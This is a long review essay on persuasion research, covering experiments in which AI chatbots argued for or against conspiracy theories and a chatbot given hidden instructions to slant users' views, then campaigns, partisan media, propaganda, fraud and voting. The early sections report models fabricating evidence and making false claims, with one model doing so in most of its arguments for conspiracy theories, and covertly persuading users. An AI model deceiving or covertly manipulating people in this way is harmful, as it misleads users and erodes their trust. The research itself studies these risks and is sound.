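In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

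The instructions allowed the AI to lie in every version except the one that told it to be accurate. The belief scale runs from 0 to 100, and the share of false claims comes from a separate AI fact-checker.

| AI model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against | Change in belief after arguments for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | −12.1 | +13.6 |
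| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | −18.5 | +20.9 |

On average, the AI could move people about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. After GPT-4o presented fabricated evidence, one participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5.

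This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can fail to protect themselves from a persuader, but the failure is mainly one of checking facts. Like Sarah in Mercier's subway example, participants could judge the reasoning but had to take the facts on trust. A fabricated document would be a good reason to believe in a plot if it were real. A careful fabrication may be impossible to detect from the conversation alone, so people would have to check other sources, as professional fact-checkers do.

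The experiment with accurate claims supports this interpretation. When GPT-4o had to keep to the truth, its arguments for conspiracy theories lost almost two-thirds of their effect, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Part of the loss occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15 per cent of conversations, and often argued against it. In comparable conversations where it followed instructions, arguments for the theory were still about 3 points less effective than arguments against, though the margin of error was almost as large. Participants seem to have responded to how well the claims supported the conclusion, but not to whether the claims were true.

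Accurate claims can still mislead. In the standard version, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average. For example, the AI could mention that a government had once lied about something similar and leave out everything that counted against the theory. Listeners apparently didn't allow enough for what it had left out.

The true side did better on other measures. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for one. In the last experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with any model, and chance could explain the rise. People may be more careful about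 what they say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe, though participants only said what they would post.

The researchers also told participants that the AI had misled them and then had it rebut its own false claims. This correction reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. The result is reassuring, but participants might have believed whatever they were told last, especially because the researchers vouched for it.

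People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political identity made no clear difference. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a finding by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when its information is badly wrong.

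The effect of persuasion also depends on how the model behaves. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A person talking to that model would have become better informed without getting better at judging arguments.

### A short warning

If people make too little allowance for one-sided evidence, reminding them that it may be one-sided should help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models make mistakes, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way".

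In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learnt which way it would try to shift their opinion. The AI almost always argued against the participant's existing opinion.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference beyond the general warning. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, so people were apparently not just rejecting the technology.

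The size of the reduction is less certain than that margin suggests, because it depends on whether the researchers average percentages or points. In points, people without a warning moved by about 8 on average, and the warnings cut that by about 2, a reduction of only about a quarter. The two methods give different results because the AI moved people much further on some topics than on others.

Still, a warning of a few sentences made people noticeably harder to persuade. People could allow for a persuader's motives but had not fully done so on their own. Students judging websites showed the same gap between ability and habit. But Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not compare honest with dishonest persuasion. The warning may have made people better at resisting misleading arguments, or it may have made them resist good arguments just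 as much.

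## Persuasion measured in ordinary life

People who take part in survey experiments are paid to listen. In ordinary life, people can change the channel, close the door or talk about something else, and most attempts to persuade them have little effect. Larger effects come from sources that people return to for years and from governments that silence all competing sources. Fraudsters also do great harm, although they fail with nearly everyone they approach.

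### A chatbot with hidden instructions

AI systems can change opinions by around 10 points out of 100 when researchers assign people to talk to them about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a service with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. After four weeks, when users had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

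For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

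The chatbot had hidden instructions to be discreet. It could bring up basic income only once, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it fits into conversations about work and money, and because politicians seldom discuss it, which should make opinions easy to change.

They expected nearly everyone in the group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60 per cent of the group. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

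| | Effect (standard deviations) | Change on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| Hidden persuasion, people it reached | 0.068 | 0.09 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The effect of hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues also calculated that, in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden instructions would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

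The second row of the table separates rarity from everything else. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was about twice the average effect. The tenfold gap between the open conversation and the hidden persuasion therefore breaks down as

$$\frac{0.36}{0.034} \approx \underbrace{2}_{\text{few people reached}} \times \underbrace{5.3}_{\text{weaker effect on those reached}}$$

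Resistance may explain some of the remaining factor of five, but it probably also matters that the hidden messages were shorter and people had more time to forget them. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation and 212 in an open one. The researchers asked for people's opinions immediately after the open conversation, but possibly weeks after the hidden message. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those the message reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is rough because the researchers selected these people afterwards, based on how they had used the chatbot.

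Repetition didn't seem to make the messages more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for them heard more than twice as many as people with the fewest openings, but their opinions changed no more. They may have resisted the messages, though people who often talk about the economy may also have firmer views about it.

Some users apparently noticed. Those whose chatbot had the hidden instructions were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they had trusted it as much as other users did and used it about as often.

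An earlier test on the same service is more worrying. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, after instructing it either to present a positive view or to give both sides. The positive version made opinions of social media more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can therefore change opinions when people are discussing the subject itself. The effect on politics is limited at present because people rarely discuss it with chatbots. Only about 0.7 per cent of conversations during the experiment concerned the 2026 midterm elections. That limit will weaken if more people start asking chatbots how to vote.

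The study also tested only one obscure issue, so its results may not apply to others. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on divisive subjects, where people's views are firmer. But effects could be larger outside the study, because a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, slant its answers on many subjects at once, and do so for years. The researchers had also warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

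### Campaigns at the door

Election campaigns try to persuade people who haven't asked to hear from them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 American field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising, then ran nine more with a national canvassing organisation. They concluded that, on average, these efforts have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months persuades one voter in 800, though the figure could be as high as one in 175. They had less evidence about television and online advertising.

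The result can't be due to rival campaigns cancelling each other out, because an opposing campaign doesn't know which voters the researchers assigned to receive a visit and so can't reply only to them. Voters weren't just tired of canvassers either, since most people in these contests had received no other visit of this kind. But the experiments don't cover everything a campaign does. A candidate may win votes by changing position or getting better press coverage, and campaigns can persuade their supporters to turn out.

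Campaigns did change minds in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on single proposals. Kalla and Broockman explain this by the lack of party labels. In a general election, most voters can learn what they want to know from the label, so a leaflet adds little. Contacting voters many months before a general election also had an effect, but only when researchers measured it immediately. The effect was about 3 percentage points once Kalla and Broockman excluded one unusual study, and it had faded in the two studies that checked again later.

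The zero effect suggests that spending on leaflets is unlikely to win an election, but it is poor evidence that voters think critically. A voter who supports the same party whatever anyone says will ignore a canvasser's accurate information as well as any attempt at manipulation.

Another kind of canvassing has longer-lasting effects. In Kalla and Broockman (2019), *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers asked for people's views without judging them, told a story about someone affected, and invited a story in return. The conversations about immigration reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. An effect of that size would leave the average person more favourable than about 53 per cent of people who had not had such a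 conversation. The conversations about transgender people had a similar effect in person and about half that effect by phone.

Conversations with the same arguments but no exchange of stories had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the view that people respond mainly to good arguments, and it contrasts with the AI experiments, in which facts worked better than most other techniques. Perhaps voters had already heard the usual arguments about immigration. Kalla and Broockman favour another explanation, that stories and respectful listening make people less defensive, so they argue back less. If so, the method works partly by making people less critical of what they hear. But somebody who has never met an unauthorised immigrant may also learn from a story how a law affects a family, and it is reasonable to take that into account.

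### Partisan television

Viewers choose their television channel and may watch it for hundreds of hours a year, so it has a much better chance of influencing them than a canvasser does. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), the participants were roughly 800 people who said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week. Nine in ten were Republicans. The researchers offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to switch in late 2020, and quizzed them to check that they were watching. Those offered the money averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week.

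The two channels covered different things. CNN, for example, gave much more time to how serious the pandemic was, while Fox consistently implied that Joe Biden supported defunding the police. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the people who switched became 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding. Their support for voting by mail rose by 7 points. They also became more aware of bias at Fox, but they didn't change party. Most went back to Fox afterwards, and many of the effects seem to have faded.

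These Fox viewers were committed partisans, but motivated reasoning evidently didn't stop them from learning from a channel they would normally avoid. Their earlier beliefs must have depended partly on what Fox had left out, and viewers can't easily notice a story that never appears. They could have watched both channels, but few people will do that unless they are paid.

Payment makes this experiment unlike ordinary viewing. Economists have avoided this problem by using accidental differences in how cable companies offered channels. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns whose cable companies had added Fox by the 2000 election with towns whose companies had not. They estimated that Fox raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox's channel number, which varies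 from place to place and affects how much people watch. Where the number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican share of their vote rose by 0.3 percentage points.

That effect, from a few minutes of viewing a week, is more than twice Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact. The comparison is loose because those minutes are an average and continue for years. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a whole channel could change vote shares by up to 6 or 7 per cent in later years. A shift of that size would decide many elections, but the estimate is less certain than the result for channel numbers because it comes from a model of how viewers choose channels and change their views.

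### The case that propaganda mostly fails

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier makes the general case that the public resists persuasion. He argues from evolution that if speakers could make listeners believe anything, speakers would exploit this, and listeners would do better to ignore everyone. Since people still listen to each other, they must have ways of rejecting most of the messages that would harm them. Mercier calls these checks open vigilance.

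People compare a claim with what they already believe and are wary if it doesn't fit. They also weigh the speaker's arguments, and consider whether the source is likely to know and whether it has their interests at heart. This vigilance is "open" because these checks help people accept true messages as well as reject false ones. Mercier compares it to the way omnivores eat. They have more to gain from trying new foods than animals that eat only one, but they must also be more careful about poison.

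Mercier thinks it is closer to the truth to say that people doubt by default and need effort to be persuaded, though many psychologists have assumed the reverse. If someone is too tired or distracted to weigh an argument, he expects them to fall back on what they already believed.

Mercier therefore predicts that mass persuasion will usually fail. A government or advertiser addresses millions of strangers, can't answer their individual objections, and often has an obvious interest in being believed. Propaganda should succeed mainly when it agrees with what the audience already thinks. He draws on the historian Ian Kershaw, who found that Nazi propaganda did well when it built on existing prejudices but failed to win Germans over to the killing of disabled people. On this view, people often repeat propaganda because it is dangerous not to, or because it justifies something they wanted to do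 anyway.

Historians judge the effects of propaganda from letters, diaries and secret police reports, so economists have looked for ways to measure them. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared areas with stronger and weaker radio signals. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast pro-government political news, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the radio. By the election that March, radio was increasing support for the Nazis.

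Under the dictatorship, radio helped the Nazis recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect depended heavily on what people already thought. Broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and reduced support for Nazi policies in places with little such history. This fits Mercier's account very well. Yet radio had first slowed the Nazis' rise and then helped it, so it mattered who controlled the broadcasts.

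Schooling is harder for Mercier to explain. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys of about 5,300 Germans from 1996 and 2006. People who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as Germans overall to hold extreme anti-Semitic views, half a century after the regime fell. The increase was greatest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so existing prejudice mattered here too.

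The same generation also lived through the war as children, which could have affected their views, and the surveys can't separate the effects of school from those of the Hitler Youth. Even so, open vigilance gives children little protection in such a system. They have few beliefs to check a lesson against, they have good reason to trust teachers about most things, and the regime had removed anyone who might have contradicted the teachers. Most of that generation did not hold extreme views when surveyed, but the small minority who did had grown considerably.

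### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of more than half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, encouraged the killing. David Yanagizawa-Drott measured its effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) by comparing villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He used later prosecutions to count the people who had taken part. He estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to participate, roughly 10 per cent of all perpetrators.

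So about 90 per cent of participants would have taken part without the radio, but tens of thousands would not have. Much of the station's effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, as people joined in with others who had heard the broadcasts. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted killers for *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), gives radio a smaller role. He found that most had joined after someone recruited them face to face, and that the timing and location of the violence did not match the broadcasts well. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because someone recruited by a neighbour may not have known that the neighbour listened to RTLM.

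Neither study shows whether the broadcasts changed people's beliefs. The broadcasts may instead have shown people who already hated Tutsis that the authorities approved of killing them and that others would join in. Elizabeth Levy Paluck's field experiment in Rwanda, *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), makes this plausible. For a year, some communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed listeners' behaviour and their sense of what other people approved of, but hardly changed their personal beliefs.

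Government radio after the genocide seems to have had a deeper effect. Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand, in *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), again used Rwanda's hills to compare people who could and could not receive broadcasts promoting national unity. Those within range trusted the other ethnic group more and were more willing to meet its members. The propaganda served a good cause, and listeners had strong reasons to want peace, but the result is still evidence that a government can change attitudes by radio.

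Mercier is right that propaganda seldom converts its opponents, but that is less reassuring when the audience is young or when part of it already leans towards violence. These studies also measure only what radio or living in a certain place added to everything else the regime did. The Nazis controlled newspapers, cinemas and public meetings too, so Germans with a poor radio signal still met plenty of propaganda. The total effect could be much larger than the effect of radio alone, and nobody has found a comparison that would measure it.

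### Who meets false news online

People in free countries can choose their sources, and most rarely choose the worst ones. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem* (2020) that sites known for false news accounted for 0.15 per cent of the time Americans spent on television, computers and phones, and news of every kind for only about 14 per cent.

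A small minority of people accounts for most of the exposure to false news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues followed 16,442 registered voters on Twitter for *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2019). One per cent of them received 80 per cent of the exposure to false news sources. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked web browsing during the same election for *Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2016 US Election* (2020). Forty-four per cent of Americans visited an untrustworthy site, but 62 per cent of the visits came from the fifth of people whose news reading was most conservative. Ryan Moore, Ross Dahlke and Jeffrey Hancock repeated the study for the 2020 election and found that the share of people visiting such sites had fallen to 26 per cent.

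Heavy readers of false news are mostly people who already agree with it, so the stories are less likely to have converted them, though they may still have hardened their views or given them something to pass on. Even 1 per cent of voters is a lot of people in a country the size of the United States, and others suffer if those people harass officials or refuse treatment for an infectious disease.

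These studies classify whole websites, so they miss misleading stories on respectable ones. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand looked at stories about COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received about 8.7 million views on Facebook, only 0.3 per cent of all views of vaccine stories. One accurate newspaper report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination reached nearly 55 million people. Its headline could easily suggest that the vaccine had killed him, though nobody had established that.

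Allen and her colleagues estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged ones. They combined view counts with effects measured in survey experiments. People scrolling past a headline probably react less than survey participants do, so the estimate of the total effect may be too high. The ratio is more reliable because the same problem affects both kinds of story. Readers of the report about the doctor had little reason to be suspicious, since the newspaper was reputable and the facts were true.

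### Foreign influence operations

Governments that want to mislead another country's public can post from fake accounts or get someone the public trusts to repeat their story. Fake accounts have a poor record. Russia's Internet Research Agency used them widely on Twitter before the 2016 American election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (2023), by Gregory Eady and colleagues, compared users' exposure to the agency's posts with their survey answers. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

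AI did not immediately change this. In 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described five influence operations that had used its models. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, where 1 is a campaign that stays within one community or platform and 6 is one that triggers a policy response or violence. None scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In August 2026 OpenAI described an elaborate Russian campaign, built around a website of copied academic work, that also appeared to have reached relatively small audiences.

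Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did better. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

The Russian operators ran a research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. They also made fake recordings. In one, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to reveal that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government denied it. In Peru, by the operators' own account, they posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles in the Second World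 War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian report of one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to publish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also posted batches of comments on social media, which drew few likes or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Across the campaigns, OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did.

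This is what we would expect from open vigilance, but it also shows how that vigilance can be evaded. Readers who ignore strangers on social media may trust an outlet they know. Here the outlet's editors had failed to check who was writing for them, and an ordinary reader could hardly have found that out.

The ratings measure how far a story travelled and who responded to it, so a story can be rated 5 even if few people believed it. Officials may deny a rumour because they fear it will spread. The operators also had reasons to exaggerate to their superiors, and OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Nobody has published a survey of what Bolivians or Peruvians thought before and after.

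### Fraud

A fraudster can succeed by persuading far fewer people than a candidate needs to win an election. If a political message reaches a million people and persuades one in 10,000, it gains 100 votes, or 0.01% of the people reached. If the message is a fraud with the same success rate and each victim loses $5,000, the sender collects $500,000.

Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the Federal Bureau of Investigation's annual report. That averages about $50 per person in the country, but about $19,000 for each of the roughly 860,000 complaints. The total includes losses by businesses and losses from some crimes that require no deception, but it leaves out the losses of the many victims who never report. Most people are not defrauded in a given year. David Burnes and colleagues pooled surveys in *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older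 Adults in the United States* (2017) and estimated that about one in 18 older adults falls victim each year.

Fraudsters can even benefit from people's scepticism. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research considered emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for a fee. Sending them costs almost nothing, but replying to each person who answers takes time. A story that most people recognise as a fraud deters those who would back out before paying, so the sender doesn't waste time on them. Herley's argument rests on a mathematical model rather than a study of real fraudsters, but it explains why such a well-known trick has survived.

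Other frauds are hard for anyone to spot. Phishing emails try to get people to click on a harmful link. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten fake ones to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. About 10 per cent clicked on a link in the first month, and by the end more than half had clicked at least once. Fewer than 2 per cent fell for a request to update a password, but 31 per cent clicked on a link about a supposed change to the holiday policy. Clicking on a link is a much smaller mistake than handing over savings, and busy people open many links without thinking. Still, trained employees clicked almost as often as untrained ones, with a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

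## Votes, juries and crowds

A false belief can swing a vote only if many people share it, whereas a fraudster can profit from a handful of victims. A public can therefore judge better than most of its members if their mistakes cancel out. This can work well when a politically balanced group rates news articles, but it works less well when voters think about the economy, because many of them make the same mistakes.

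### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known version of this argument in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, above 50 per cent. He also assumed that the votes are independent, so one voter being right does not change the chance that another is right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

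If there are $n$ voters, an odd number, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of the voters are right.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
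|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A group's vote can be very reliable even if each member is barely better than a coin toss, but if each is slightly worse, adding voters makes the result worse.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they may still have seen the same evidence. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of several radiologists reading one X-ray, who are likely to make the same mistake if the image is poor.

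Suppose the evidence voters share is sound 80 per cent of the time and misleading the other 20 per cent. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when it is sound and 0.35 when it is misleading, or 55 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.55). A majority of 101 such voters is right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if their errors were independent. Even a million voters could not do better than 80 per cent, because the majority goes wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

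The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Elections often depend on what people want as well as on what is true, so a voter's choice can be poor by someone else's values without being a mistake.

### What voters know

Many voters know little about politics. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget. Only 14 per cent named Social Security, the public pension system, though it was far larger than foreign aid.

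Scores on political quizzes may understate how well people vote. Steinmetz and Asbrock (2025), in *From political to democratic sophistication*, object that researchers set out to study how people think about politics but ended up testing which facts people know. They cite research in which voters generally picked parties that matched their own policy views, whether they knew a little or a lot about politics.

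A majority can also choose the right answer when most voters don't know it. Suppose that 20 per cent of voters know the right answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess. About half of the guessers will be right, so the right answer gets about 60 per cent of the vote. The majority is wrong only if more than 62.5 per cent of the uninformed voters choose the wrong answer.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro are the best-known defenders of the public on these grounds. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined American opinion surveys going back to 1935. Of 1,128 policy questions asked more than once, 58 per cent showed no significant change in the public's overall answer. Opinion seldom swung back and forth, and most of the larger changes had an obvious cause. In a recession, for instance, fewer people wanted to spend money on the space programme.

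Individuals are much less steady, and often give different answers when pollsters interview them again. LSE's *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters* (2016) attributes some of this to vague questions and other survey flaws. Random errors mostly cancel out in a national average, whether they come from the survey or from people who have never thought about the question.

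Stable opinion can still be wrong. Page and Shapiro argue that the public responds sensibly to the information it receives, but that officials often distort that information, especially about foreign affairs. They found that experts and commentators on television were associated with very large changes in opinion. Averaging people's answers won't correct the error if the experts mislead everyone in the same way.

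### Shared mistakes about the economy

In *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002), Caplan argues that voters also share mistakes of their own. He compared the answers of 1,510 members of the American public with those of 250 economists in a 1996 survey. One set of questions asked why the economy was not doing better. The table gives average answers on a scale from 0 (not a reason) to 2 (a major reason).

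| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 |

If the public's errors were random, the average answers of the public and economists would be close, as they are on the question about education. Caplan checked whether differences in interests or politics explained the gap. Adjusting for income and job security narrowed it only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it a little. Among the public, a person's level of education made a big difference. With other characteristics held constant, 69 per cent of the least educated saw immigration as a major problem for the economy,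 compared with 26 per cent of the most educated.

Economists can also share mistaken views. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American areas facing more competition from Chinese imports had higher unemployment and lower wages. Their finding makes the public's worry about jobs going overseas look more reasonable than it did in 1996. The public's answer on foreign aid is harder to defend, because aid was about 1 per cent of the federal budget. Caplan has good evidence that voters share some large errors, but disagreement with economists is only a rough measure of how many.

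### Sharks, droughts and football

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters make a different shared error, punishing governments for misfortunes that no government could have prevented. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Tourists stayed away, and some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson. In that autumn's election, Wilson's vote share in the four main beach counties was about 3 percentage points lower than his earlier results there and the results in the rest of the state would suggest.

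In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) looked at all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party did about half a point worse in the county where an attack happened, a difference that could easily be chance. They also compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without any shark attack. The gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 per cent of these elections and statistically significant in 27 per cent. With a sound method, it should be significant in about 5 per cent.

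Achen and Bartels reply in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018) that they never claimed shark attacks usually affect elections. They say the 1916 attacks emptied hotels and voters had someone to blame, which is seldom true of a shark attack. They add that coastal counties differ from inland ones in many ways, so their votes unsurprisingly often shift differently. These are fair points about the other elections, but the second weakens their own case, since something other than sharks could also have shifted the Jersey Shore vote in 1916.

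Research on other events has been no more decisive. *Democracy for Realists* also reports that voters punish governments for droughts and floods. *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* re-examined that finding and earlier ones on tornadoes and college football, and each held up well in some respects and badly in others. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* presents the critics' view that most of these effects are probably false positives or exaggerations. In *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, Müller and Kneafsey compare Irish election results since 1922 with sports results and report that matches had no effect on how people voted.

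Voters could also have a good reason to react to a disaster. A president doesn't cause a flood, but a slow or incompetent response to it is useful evidence about whether to re-elect them. The case that voters blindly punish bad luck is therefore much weaker than the case that they share false beliefs about the economy.

### Judges and juries

Jurors have to hear evidence from both sides, so they work in much better conditions than voters. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with more than 300 trials in four American cities. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) gives the results for trials in which the jury reached a verdict.

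| | Trials in the 1950s | Trials in 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both would acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Only the judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Only the jury convicted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in 80 per cent of the earlier trials and 77 per cent of the later ones. But both convict most defendants, so they would have agreed in about 62 per cent of cases even if their decisions had been unrelated.

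Agreement is also an imperfect test of accuracy, because a judge and jury who agree may both be wrong. Spencer calculated how accurate juries could be, given how often they agree with judges. If judge and jury are each right with probability $p$ and make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.77$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.87, so the jury would be wrong in about one trial in eight. The true error rate is probably higher, because a witness who lies convincingly can fool both the judge and the jury. Spencer used a more detailed model to estimate that about one in ten convictions in the later trials was wrong. The estimate is uncertain, and those trials were not a representative sample.

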